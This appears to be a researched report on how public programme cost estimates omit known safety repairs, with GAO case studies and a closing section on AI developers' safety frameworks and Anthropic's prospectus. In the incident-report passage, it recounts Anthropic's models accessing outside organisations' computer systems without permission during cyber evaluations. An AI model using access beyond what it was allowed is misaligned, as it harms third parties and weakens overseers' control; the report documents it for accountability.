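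Officials told GAO that most of the variances were low risk, that all of them had closure plans, and that the programme negotiated the costs with Lockheed Martin. They couldn't provide data to support any of this. The programme's database didn't record the risk, closure plan, cost or timetable for any variance, and the information was scattered across hundreds of documents. In June 2025 the programme requested over $283 million to correct some of the 475 defects and pay for other work, so this figure isn't the cost of repairing all of them.

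GAO found that the F-35 programme didn't know what these repairs would cost in total, so nobody could check whether its cost estimates included enough for them. The findings don't prove that the estimates leave the repairs out, because some of the money may be in the contracts or in the maintenance forecast.

The programme handled a different shortfall better. In July 2024 it began accepting F-35s that could be used for training but not for combat, because a set of hardware and software upgrades wasn't ready. It withheld about $5 million per aircraft and said it would release part of the money when Lockheed Martin met certain criteria, such as showing that the weapons worked. By May 2025 it had accepted 174 of these aircraft, which implies it was withholding about $870 million. This gives Lockheed Martin a reason to finish the upgrades, although the $5 million isn't an estimate of what they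 will cost.

### Test plans that assume success

A repair isn't finished until the system passes a test. Many plans budget for a single test, which is reasonable only if the repair is almost certain to work.

Suppose a test costs $50 million and the repaired system has a 70 percent chance of passing. After each failure, engineers spend $30 million on changes and test again with the same chance of success. On average the programme will need 1/0.7, or 1.43, tests, and will have 0.43 failures. The expected cost is therefore:

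Expected cost = (1.43 × 50) + (0.43 × 30) = about $84 million

A plan that assumes success includes only $50 million. The first two tests have a 9 percent chance of both failing, in which case the programme will spend at least $210 million.

GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency had regularly failed to complete its annual test plan for a decade. It blamed bad weather and the pandemic, but also found that the agency routinely scheduled more tests than it could probably carry out, with little or no spare time between them. Between March 2017 and September 2020, the agency reported costs to Congress for only 32 of 70 flight tests, accounting for $1.3 billion of the $3.5 billion or more that it had requested. It generally left out tests that it had delayed or cancelled, even when it had already spent money on them, which made the consequences of its scheduling hard to see. These findings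 don't show how often the agency failed to budget for retesting after a repair, but a schedule with so little spare time is unlikely to have room for a retest.

The F-35 programme took a more expensive risk. It started building aircraft in 2006, while it was still developing them, and didn't complete development until 2024. Officials told GAO that this overlap was the main cause of the variances, many of which were found in durability tests that simulate years of use. By building aircraft before these tests were complete, the programme was in effect assuming that the tests would reveal few serious problems. When a test revealed a fault, the programme had to correct the design and also deal with every affected aircraft it had already delivered.

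### Why repairs get left out

One explanation is optimism. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people base forecasts on the details of their own project and give too little weight to how similar projects turned out, an error they called the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross later tested this on students finishing their theses, who had little reason to lie because they had no budget to win. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) reports that the students expected to take 34 days on average but took about 56, and that fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

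Optimism is a good explanation for test plans that assume success, because planners who expect a project to go well don't expect its tests to fail. It may also explain why F-35 officials were confident that most variances were low risk. But it doesn't explain why $2.7 billion was missing from the health record estimate, because the office that left it out had been given the figure.

Another possibility is that people understate costs deliberately to get their projects approved. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), a study of 258 transport projects, concluded that lying was the best explanation for the low estimates. Nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28 percent. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues reasoned that honest mistakes should be too high about as often as too low, and that forecasters should improve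 with experience, but the estimates had not improved in 70 years.

Honest mistakes can also produce consistent overruns among approved projects, so the overruns alone don't show that estimators were dishonest, as Eliasson and Fosgerau argued in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013). Suppose that many projects would each cost $100 million, and that honest estimators put half of them at $80 million and half at $120 million. The estimates are right on average. But if the government approves only projects with estimates below $100 million, every approved project will run over by 25 percent. Omitted repairs could become common among approved projects in the same way. If some teams include a repair and others forget it, the teams that forgot will have cheaper proposals and a better chance of approval.

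Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), objected to Flyvbjerg measuring overruns against estimates made before the design was settled. A project that grows after that estimate will show an overrun even if nobody misjudged the cost of the original version. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the early estimate is the right one because governments rely on it when they decide to build. They are right when the aim is to judge those decisions, but the size of an overrun is still weak evidence of anyone's motives.

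There is some direct evidence of deception. In the 1980s the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on public transport forecasts, and many told him they had revised their figures because their superiors didn't like the results. In the health record case, the false statements to Congress look suspicious, particularly because the office repeated them after receiving the $2.7 billion figure. But the inspector general attributed the omission to officials' belief that they weren't responsible for reporting the cost. The head of the hospitals' branch also told a congressional hearing in February 2020 that the building work would cost billions, so the Department as a whole wasn't keeping it secret.

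Spending limits can have the same effect as optimism or deception, even when everyone is honest and well informed. The cost of keeping the F-35 flying is an example. The share of time that the aircraft could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2025. The programme office said it needed $13.7 billion more than planned through 2031 to raise that share to 80 percent by 2030, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026).

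Only about $2.2 billion of the $13.7 billion is for a new plan, which includes spare parts, a backlog of repairs and a programme to control corrosion. The other $11.5 billion makes up for shortfalls in the armed services' planned funding. For 2027 to 2031, the programme office estimated it needed $50.8 billion, but the services had budgeted only $38.1 billion, a quarter less. Most of the $13.7 billion is therefore for costs that were included in the estimate but not budgeted for.

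The programme's earlier forecasts left work out. For years the programme underestimated how many spare parts it would need, and it failed to provide the parts, equipment and staff to deal with corrosion. The programme office blamed a historical preference for buying aircraft over paying to maintain them. The new plan may also be incomplete, because GAO found that it doesn't resolve a long-running problem with access to the technical data that military mechanics need for repairs.

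NASA faced a similar but smaller gap in 2003. GAO reported that the agency's managers chose shuttle upgrades without regard to a spending limit and endorsed $416 million of projects for the following year, but NASA had requested only $379 million. A spending limit makes an estimate misleading if managers remove repairs from the estimate until it fits the budget. They can instead publish what the work will cost alongside what they have to spend.

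Sometimes people leave a repair out of an estimate because they don't yet know what it involves. In November 2018, six months after the Department signed the main contract, the Veterans Health Administration first learned that its hospitals would need building upgrades. The Department was still adding requirements in January 2021, and one director told VA OIG that a reliable estimate was nearly impossible without them. The branch still produced a rough figure of $2.7 billion when it knew about 80 percent of the requirements. The missing requirements explain why that figure was unreliable, but not why the reported total still included nothing for the work a year and a half later.

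In the health record and missile defence cases, the people preparing the estimates left out costs that somebody else was going to pay. This explanation is simpler than the others because it doesn't require them to have been optimistic, dishonest or ignorant, though they may have been glad of the lower total. An office that has to defend its own budget will naturally count only what comes out of that budget, unless somebody with authority over all the offices insists on a single total.

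### How common the problem is

Nobody knows how often cost estimates leave out known safety repairs. The closest figure comes from a 2012 review in which GAO judged 15 of 16 programme estimates to be less than fully reliable. If those 16 had been a random sample, the true share of unreliable estimates would probably be above 70 percent, but auditors tend to choose programmes that are large or in trouble, or that Congress has asked about, so the share among all programmes could be lower. An estimate can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to missing repairs, such as poor records or out-of-date prices.

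In its 2022 review of missile defence, GAO checked whether seven programme estimates included all life-cycle costs. None fully met this standard, and five met it only partially. Yet GAO rated all seven as "substantially" comprehensive overall, because it averaged this result with scores for the technical baseline, the work breakdown and the recording of assumptions. A reader who saw only the overall rating could have missed that costs were left out. The seven estimates weren't a random sample, and the missing costs were mostly for routine upkeep.

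To measure the problem properly, researchers would need to choose programmes at random, obtain each one's list of known deficiencies, and count how many of the repairs have a cost in the estimate. This could be difficult. The F-35 programme, for example, lists 830 variances, but the costs are in hundreds of documents, so even its managers couldn't easily do the count.

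## How auditors detect missing fixes

Auditors can find missing fixes by comparing a programme's engineering records with its cost estimate, because a fix left out of the estimate appears only in the engineering records.

### Matching faults to costs

The comparison has five steps.

1. Collect the known deficiencies. The auditor makes a single list from test reports, accident and inspection findings, and waivers. The list should include faults the programme has marked as closed, because some programmes, such as the F-35, close a fault long before they finish the repairs.
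2. Match each deficiency to a line in the work breakdown structure. Titles such as "system integration" are too vague to show whether a line includes a particular repair. The auditor therefore also reads the dictionary that describes the work under each line, and asks the manager responsible for it.
3. Trace the line to its basis of estimate, which is the document showing how the estimators arrived at the price. Somebody outside the programme should be able to reproduce the figure from it.
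4. Check the funding and the date. The auditor finds out which account will pay, whether the people who control that account have agreed, and whether the money will arrive before the system has to meet the requirement.
5. Compare the result with an independent cost estimate, line by line, because two totals can match even when the lines behind them don't.

These steps produce a deficiency register, which lists each known deficiency with its fix, cost, funding, owner and date. The register below is for an invented chemical plant whose managers report a cost to complete of $600 million and plan to start production in 2029.

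| Deficiency and source | Fix and owner | Cost in the estimate | Basis of estimate | Funding and date | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valves stick in cold weather (test report) | New valves; mechanical team | $12 million | Supplier's quotation | Project budget, 2028 | Included |
| Pumps keep running after a power cut (accident finding) | New shutdown software; controls team | None | None | None | Omitted |
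| Fire doors below the required rating (temporary waiver) | New doors; site maintenance office | None | None | Maintenance budget, 2029, but no agreement | Omitted |
| Main tank doesn't mix evenly (test report) | New mixer; process team | $30 million | One engineer's opinion, with no calculation | Project budget, 2028 | Unsupported |
| Too few leak detectors (inspection finding) | More detectors; safety team | $8 million | Price paid at a similar plant | Project budget, 2031 | Included, but too late |

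Suppose the plant's engineers think the software will cost $40 million and the doors $15 million. The cost to complete is then at least $655 million. The managers left the doors out of the estimate because they expect the maintenance office to buy them.

The estimate does include $30 million for the mixer, but nobody can tell whether that is too low, too high or about right. The price of the leak detectors is sound, but they are due two years after production starts. The managers will have to find the money sooner, delay production, or run the plant without enough detectors.

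Suppose an outside team prepares an independent estimate using only the plant's own work breakdown. The team prices the mixer at $70 million because similar plants had to redesign theirs. Its total is $640 million, 7 percent above the managers' figure. Comparing the two estimates reveals the $40 million underestimate for the mixer but not the $55 million of missing work. If the team had also received the list of deficiencies, it would have included that work, and its total would have been $695 million.

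### How GAO audits an estimate

GAO's auditors usually start with the estimate rather than the faults. *Behind the Scenes* (Leotta, 2025), a presentation on GAO's cost audits, lists the documents they request, including the technical baseline, the work breakdown and its dictionary, the working cost model, the supporting data and any independent estimate. The list doesn't mention test reports, accident findings or waivers, although auditors can ask for other items. Auditors then interview the programme's staff and send the programme their written analysis for comment. They may raise a score if the programme supplies more evidence. GAO calls an estimate reliable only if it substantially or fully meets all four of its criteria.

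GAO fully assessed 88 cost estimates between 2014 and 2023 and judged only six reliable. Like the 16 programmes in its 2012 review, these weren't a random sample. Of the 82 unreliable estimates, 18 failed on a single criterion. For 15 of them it was credibility, which includes having an independent estimate. Only one failed solely because it wasn't comprehensive.

One of Leotta's examples shows why auditors need a list of outstanding work. The US Air Force began a programme in 2018 to improve its command and control of space operations. GAO found that the programme's 2021 estimate only minimally met the standard for comprehensiveness. It recommended that the programme draw up a prioritised list of outstanding work and link it to the requirements, rather than produce a new estimate, because it believed this would address the cause of the estimate's problems. The Department of Defense agreed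 and expected to have the list by August 2025.

Auditors can't match some estimates to a list of faults. Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is building a facility to handle spent fuel from warships. The cost has risen by more than $2 billion, and by 2025 the office was revising its baseline for the fourth time. GAO found that the third revision left out some costs and didn't report costs by work breakdown structure. Naval Reactors also hadn't obtained an independent estimate for it. Leotta doesn't say whether any of the missing costs were for safety repairs, and an auditor would have struggled to tell from that estimate.

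### The audit of the shuttle's return to flight

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam from its external fuel tank had made a hole in its wing during launch. The accident board made 29 recommendations and said that NASA should carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. In July 2004 NASA estimated that returning the shuttle to flight would cost $2,217 million over US fiscal years 2003 to 2009. GAO reviewed the estimate and published its findings that November.

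GAO reported that the $2,217 million covered only the recommendations NASA had to carry out before the first flight. NASA had no definitive estimate for the full set. According to SpaceNews, a NASA spokesman had described the figure differently two months earlier, saying that $1.1 to $1.45 billion was for changes before the first flight and that the rest would pay for all the board's other recommendations and for higher standards NASA had set itself.

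Outsiders couldn't have settled the disagreement, because NASA had no breakdown by activity for 2006 to 2009, which accounted for $1,067 million, or 48 percent of the total. If that sum included money for the other 14 recommendations, an auditor had no line items to match them to. The 2005 figures were only slightly more helpful. The largest item, at $177 million out of $643 million, was "other", which combined engine assessments, hardware processing and work on fitting the shuttle's systems together.

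NASA had also not finished reviewing most of the work. An internal control board studied each problem, chose a solution and issued a directive approving it. By July 2004 the board had issued directives for work worth $655 million, or 29 percent of the estimate. Another 39 percent had been to the board but had no directive, and the remaining 32 percent was still in review. The board had approved only 18 percent of the cost for 2005, the year NASA planned to fly.

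GAO asked for the documents behind some of the larger items. NASA supplied the board's directives, but many had no attachments, and the attachments to the others mostly gave broad figures without calculations. One request was for $1.8 million for equipment to receive pictures from a camera on the fuel tank. It allotted $1.516 million to a NASA centre for equipment, labour, subcontractors and travel, and $290,000 to antennas and trucks, but included no calculations for either amount. NASA officials said the managers who approved the directives had trusted their staff to calculate the figures correctly and keep the evidence.

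Many of the estimates also relied on contract changes that NASA was still negotiating. NASA had let contractors start work on 17 such changes before agreeing a final cost and fee. It had set limits totalling $147.5 million on these changes but expected them to cost about $325 million in all, or 15 percent of the total estimate. GAO considers this practice risky because the final price can be much higher than expected. A buyer also has less bargaining power once work is under way. If the 17 changes had cost 50 percent more than NASA expected, the total estimate would have risen by about $160 million, or 7 percent.

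NASA reported some exclusions itself. In its August 2004 plan, NASA said its estimate covered all known potential costs but had no reserve for problems that might be found after the first two flights. NASA (2005) added that its figures excluded other costs from the accident, such as replacing some hardware. The table separates what the estimate omitted from what it included without good evidence.

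| Item | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 recommendations not required before flight | Omitted, according to GAO; included, according to NASA's spokesman | Nobody outside NASA could confirm a price |
| Replacement hardware | Omitted, as NASA disclosed in 2005 | The true cost of the accident was higher |
| Reserve for unknown problems | Omitted, as NASA disclosed | No known repair was missing, but NASA had no allowance for surprises |
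| Approved work without calculations | Included but unsupported | The price could have been too high or too low |
| The 17 unpriced contract changes | Included but unsupported | The price depended on negotiations |
| Work still under review | Included provisionally | Both the work and its price could change |

Most of GAO's detailed criticism concerned unsupported figures, which need a different remedy from missing ones. Better documents would have strengthened the case for the camera equipment's $1.8 million price, but they would not have helped with a recommendation that had no price.

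### NASA's reply and the new rule

NASA replied that its estimates would mature as engineers settled the designs, and that the unpriced contract changes were reasonable and necessary. GAO accepted that such changes could be justified to speed up the return to flight, but said NASA was using them more and more. On the missing documents, GAO pointed out that NASA itself had chosen the examples from estimates it considered mature, and most still lacked adequate evidence.

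Both sides were partly right. The estimates did mature, as the control board had approved 35 percent of the costs for 2003 to 2006 in July 2004 and 75 percent by February 2005. But unfinished designs can't explain why NASA had no calculations for work it had already approved, because people can record how they arrived at a figure before the design is final.

NASA had already tightened its rules in June 2004. Any request to the control board for more than $25 million needed an independent cost estimate, and any over $1 million needed a shuttle programme evaluation, which a cost analyst would assess. GAO thought this could make the estimates more credible if NASA followed the policy and included supporting documents.

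GAO looked at two requests made under the new rules. One was for a radar to track debris, with a price based on an agreement with the US Navy. The other was for changes to the system for reporting and correcting problems, and included detailed spreadsheets and sources for its labour rates. The programme's own evaluations showed managers what evidence was missing from each request, but didn't supply it. The radar request had no detailed cost data, and the other relied on its author's knowledge of the work.

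The rule could fail to find missing repairs in two ways. A manager could avoid an independent estimate by splitting a $60 million repair into three $20 million requests, unless somebody checked for related requests. The rule also applied only to funding requests, so a repair nobody had requested money for would never have triggered an estimate.

### What the repairs cost and achieved

NASA spent $1,105 million on returning the shuttle to flight in the three years to the end of 2005, according to the final edition of its plan, NASA (2007). In January 2004 it had estimated $597 million for those years, a little over half of the eventual cost. By July 2004 it had raised the estimate to $1,150 million, 4 percent more than the eventual cost.

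NASA later acknowledged that its earlier estimates had left out some of the work under consideration, as well as support from other parts of the agency. The July estimate was more complete and proved fairly accurate, even though GAO found that much of it lacked evidence. In this case, including all the known work seems to have mattered more than documenting the prices. But NASA was still changing its plans between January and July, so some of the increase was probably for work that nobody had identified in January.

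NASA's closing estimate of return-to-flight costs for 2003 to 2006 was $1,184 million, 20 percent below the $1,481 million it forecast in July 2004. Part of the difference may be because NASA had narrowed its definition of which activities counted as return to flight. An interim estimate was higher, at $1,267 million, even though it left out upcoming wind tunnel tests and other modification work, according to Aviation Week's *Latest cost estimate of shuttle return at $1.267B*.

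No final figure exists to compare with the full $2,217 million estimate, because from 2007 NASA paid for any remaining work out of the shuttle's operating budget and stopped reporting it separately. The estimate included $736 million for 2007 to 2009, and outsiders can't tell how much of that NASA spent, or on what.

The return to flight also took money from other programmes. Smith (2006), in *NASA's Space Shuttle Program*, a report for Congress, reports that in November 2004 NASA said it needed $762 million more than expected for 2005. It took $170 million from shuttle upgrades, $160 million from the space station, and most of the rest from research and technology for future exploration. GAO had warned that month that NASA might have to cut other programmes to cover a shortfall in its 2006 shuttle budget. NASA later estimated that return-to-flight work in 2005 cost $602 million in total,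 so at least $160 million of the $762 million apparently went on costs outside that estimate. NASA had said in 2004 that the shuttle's ordinary operating and engineering costs were rising too.

In June 2005 an independent panel led by two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, found that NASA had fully met only 12 of the 15 recommendations the board wanted completed before the shuttle flew again. NASA had not stopped all debris from coming off the fuel tank, sufficiently hardened the shuttle against impacts, or developed a proven way to inspect and repair the heat protection in orbit. Malik (2005) reported in *NASA Fails to Fully Meet Final Return to Flight Recommendations* that NASA had devised five repair methods that could be used in an emergency, but the panel didn't think NASA had tested them enough.

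The panel didn't conclude that the shuttle was unfit to fly, and Covey said he would be willing to fly on it. Harwood (2005) reported in *Shuttle safe despite missing 3 recommendations* that panel members blamed the result partly on the board's wording of its recommendations. The panel, formally the Return to Flight Task Group, said in its final report that a few of the recommendations "bordered on the impossible". NASA's new administrator, Michael Griffin, told Congress that the agency had spent a lot of money on the recommendations but didn't know how to stop all the debris.

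The $1,184 million was therefore the cost of a partly repaired shuttle. An auditor who only compared spending with the estimate would have seen that the project finished under budget. A deficiency register would also have shown that NASA hadn't fully met three safety recommendations, including the one about the kind of debris that destroyed Columbia.

### Limits of audit

Auditors can match only recorded faults, and the shuttle's next flight showed that those records can be misleading. When Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, several unexpectedly large pieces of foam came off its fuel tank. The largest came from a foam ramp that shielded cables and pipes from the airflow. After similar ramps lost foam on two early flights, NASA had changed the design and the repair rules. The plan it published in June 2005 said those changes had prevented the failures from happening again.

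An auditor would have found the earlier foam losses only by checking closed faults as well as open ones, and even then wouldn't have found the reason for the new loss. NASA had given the ramps top priority for re-examination, and its inspections before the launch found no unacceptable defects. After the flight, engineers examined a tank that workers had twice filled with very cold fuel and found large, deep cracks in the foam. A tank that had never been filled had no cracks in the same place. NASA realised that it had never examined a tank after filling it. It removed the ramps and didn't fly the shuttle again until July 2006.

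To find omitted repairs, auditors have to sample from the list of deficiencies. GAO asked NASA for evidence on selected items, mainly the most expensive. That is a sensible way to test the prices in an estimate, but it can't reveal an omitted repair, which has no price in the estimate and so can't be among its most expensive items.

A random sample of deficiencies can miss omissions if there are only a few. Suppose a programme has 100 known deficiencies, the estimate leaves out ten of them, and an auditor checks 20 at random. The auditor has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one omission. If the estimate leaves out only two, the chance falls to 36 percent. Auditors should therefore check every deficiency that could kill somebody or cost a great deal to repair, and sample randomly only from the rest.

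A list of individual items can also give too favourable an impression. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005), seven members of the shuttle panel wrote that judging the recommendations one at a time might suggest more accomplishment than a comprehensive view of NASA's effort would support. The same could be true of a deficiency register in which each repair has a price and a date, but a single small team has to do all of them in the same month.

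Auditors often report after the programme has spent much of the money. GAO worked on its shuttle review from March to September 2004, dated the report 19 November and published it on 17 December. By the end of September NASA had spent $538 million, or 45 percent of its closing estimate. The report also gave NASA no recommendations to carry out. A late audit can still improve the next budget, but auditors would have more influence if they checked the list of deficiencies before managers approved the estimate.

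Delay can also make money impossible to recover. The US Department of Energy lets the contractors that run its laboratories and plants withdraw federal money without first sending an invoice, and relies on later audits to find improper charges. The department generally has six years to recover those charges. In 2019 GAO reported that more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs over ten years had not received the required audits, and that some of those costs were already too old to recover.

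Audit offices can make the same mistakes in their own budgets. The shuttle panel expected to spend $2 million, assuming the shuttle would fly again by December 2003. By 2005 the forecast was $6 million, as *Launch Delays Cost NASA Extra $4 Million for Shuttle Oversight Board* reported.

The Department of Energy's inspector general made a larger error. For almost 30 years the office had relied on the contractors' own internal auditors to check their costs. In 2021 it decided to replace this arrangement with independent audits, which it estimated would cost $18.7 million a year. By its 2025 budget request the figure had risen to $43.7 million. GAO's *Inspector General's Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors' Costs Need Improvement* (2025) explains why. The original estimate left out necessary work beyond the audits themselves, such as reviewing the contractors' business systems.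 It also assumed that the inspector general's own staff would do all the work and that the number of contracts would stay at 23. The office has since used outside auditors, some of them more expensive, and the Department now has 25 contracts.

GAO didn't say how much of the $25 million increase came from the missing reviews. The inspector general's officials said the 2021 figure was only a rough estimate based on limited data. That was fair, but they had also used the figure to tell Congress how much extra money they would need each year. GAO's guidance says nobody should treat a rough estimate as good enough for a budget.

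The error also weakened the case for the new audits. The inspector general had expected them to recover as much as $48.75 million a year, or 2.6 times their cost. If the recoveries stay the same and the cost is $43.7 million, the ratio is only 1.1. The programme may still be worthwhile, because the additional reviews might lead to larger recoveries and audits can also deter improper charges. By December 2024 outside auditors had completed 14 audits, while the inspector general's own division hadn't finished any. The inspector general agreed to GAO's recommendation to estimate the full life-cycle cost of each way of doing the work.

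## What AI developers disclose about safety deficiencies and their cost

The largest AI developers publish safety policies and test results that an auditor could use to build part of a deficiency register, but they publish very little about what correcting the deficiencies would cost.

### What counts as a finished model

Many AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that says which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. A framework is the nearest thing an AI model has to a technical baseline for safety. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of these policies and found that nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

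Most frameworks use capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Google DeepMind sets similar levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

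A model is therefore complete for a given stage when the developer has met every condition its framework sets for models with the same abilities. Two models that cost the same to train can need very different amounts of safety work if only one crosses a threshold. A model can also be complete for use inside the company but not for release. Spending continues after release because developers typically also commit to testing released models. A life-cycle estimate has to run until the developer withdraws the model.

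The conditions for internal use are less settled. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has experts grade nine developers, recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins rather than after. Google DeepMind had by then extended its framework to internal use. If a framework sets no condition for a stage, a model can't fall short of the framework at that stage, however dangerous the model is. The same is true if a developer has published no framework, as the index found for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

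Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed its safety commitments. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards required at each, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI thought that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

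If a company will hold back an unsafe model only when its rivals do the same, the work it must finish before release depends partly on what they do, which makes the cost of completion harder to define. An estimator can price the work both with and without rivals holding back.

A bigger difficulty is that developers write their own requirements and can usually waive them, so a developer can remove a deficiency by rewriting its policy. California requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework, but a company can still revise the framework. An auditor should therefore keep the old versions. If a company dropped a requirement that its model had failed to meet, the auditor should record the change as a waiver.

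### Where developers record shortfalls

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. The findings are often about the model's abilities, which aren't deficiencies in themselves. OpenAI, for example, found that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Whether that was a deficiency depends on what OpenAI's framework required and which safeguards the released version had. An auditor therefore has to check the card against the framework for required safeguards that are missing or don't work.

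Developers' safety frameworks contain little about money. METR identified nine elements that the frameworks have in common, including security, testing and accountability, but the cost of safeguards is not among them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, but none of its headings refers to cost or funding.

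Anthropic's roadmap and risk reports are its closest public equivalents to a deficiency register. The roadmap sets out the company's plans for reducing risk through security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. The risk reports explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, with some passages removed. Since April 2026, a trust independent of shareholders has been able to ask for an outside review of a report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval.

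In its log of policy changes, Anthropic said on 2 April 2026 that it had achieved two of the roadmap's goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, a goal it then replaced with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. The other was to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are progress, but neither corrects a deficiency. Launching a project creates work, and the internal report presumably identified more. An estimator who removed both items from an estimate because the goals had been achieved would repeat the mistake of counting an F-35 fault as repaired when most of the aircraft still had it. The log entry gives no cost for the completed work or the work that follows from it.

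Incident reports are more specific about dates. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had accessed outside organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity exercises. It halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July, according to the newsletter The Signal. The Indian Express reported that the company blamed a third party's testing environment, which had allowed internet access by mistake. The fault, the date and the immediate response are therefore public, but a register would also need the permanent fix, its cost, the person responsible and the date by which it has to work. It might also need to include which company will pay, since the faulty environment belonged to a third party.

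Several developers are weak on assigning responsibility for safety. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. It also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. A repair is more likely to get money and staff if the release can't go ahead without it, although the person who can halt the release isn't necessarily the one who should carry out the repair.

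### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic published a share-sale prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amendment on 2 November. The table combines figures from The Indian Express, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Third-quarter expenses are the nine-month totals minus the first-half totals.

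| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating expenses | $16.98 billion | $17.52 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure, included in operating expenses | $8.95 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense, but it isn't a separate category in the way that safety might be. It is part of all three of the company's main costs, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Anthropic manages its computers as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

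None of those three categories is for safety. A draft of the prospectus from before the public filing didn't disclose what Anthropic had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which relied on a review by Reuters. The November amendment was filed mainly to add third-quarter results. The public filing therefore seems unlikely to include a separate safety total, although the press reports can't rule out a figure in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the prospectus is incomplete and may change, so a later version could add a safety total.

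The categories would make safety spending hard to find even if a reader had more detail. Testing a new model before release would probably count as research and development, while running a filter on customers' requests would probably count as a cost of serving customers. Research and development also includes training new models, so a reader can't treat any particular share of it as safety spending.

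Anthropic has disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The company called its estimates conservative and said that some safety research depends more on people than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

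Multiplying that 6 percent by the company's research spending wouldn't give a reliable safety budget, because the figure covers one week, leaves out salaries, and applies to an amount of computing whose cost Anthropic hasn't published. It also doesn't separate repairs of known deficiencies from research into future problems. But Anthropic was able to sort a week's computing by purpose, so it could probably do the same for a quarter and work out the cost.

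The prospectus does give dollar figures for some commitments other than safety. It includes $200 million to work with governments on the economic effects of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The company also recorded $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations in the third quarter.

Some of the cost of safety would be lost revenue, which an estimate that counted only expenses would miss. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The company told investors that it keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so it would lose part of that revenue if it caught them sooner. Not all of the violations are safety problems, so the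 full amount can't be counted as a cost of safety. Anthropic also put off training a new model by more than a month to improve its security, and its accounts don't list the delay as a cost.

In the amendment, Anthropic also says that it may "imminently" meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Rijo takes to mean that extra safety rules would apply. Because the company knows that these rules could soon take effect, a cost-to-complete estimate should include the cost of complying with them, weighted by the probability that they take effect.

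A developer may have reasons for omitting a safety figure other than a wish to hide it. Under IAS 37, a factory leaves the cost of future smoke filters out of its accounts. The same reasoning probably applies to a safeguard that a developer needs only if it releases a model, although Anthropic is an American company and US accounting rules differ in places. Investors may not miss the figure either. A repair costing $150 million would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses for half a year, too little to affect most decisions about buying the shares, even if the fault could kill people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everybody else.

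The lack of a figure also isn't evidence that Anthropic spends little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was trying to sound like a normal business and playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. If he is right, the draft prospectus could lead investors to underestimate what the company will spend. The draft did acknowledge that safety research competes with model development for computers, money and skilled researchers.

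### OpenAI, Google and Meta

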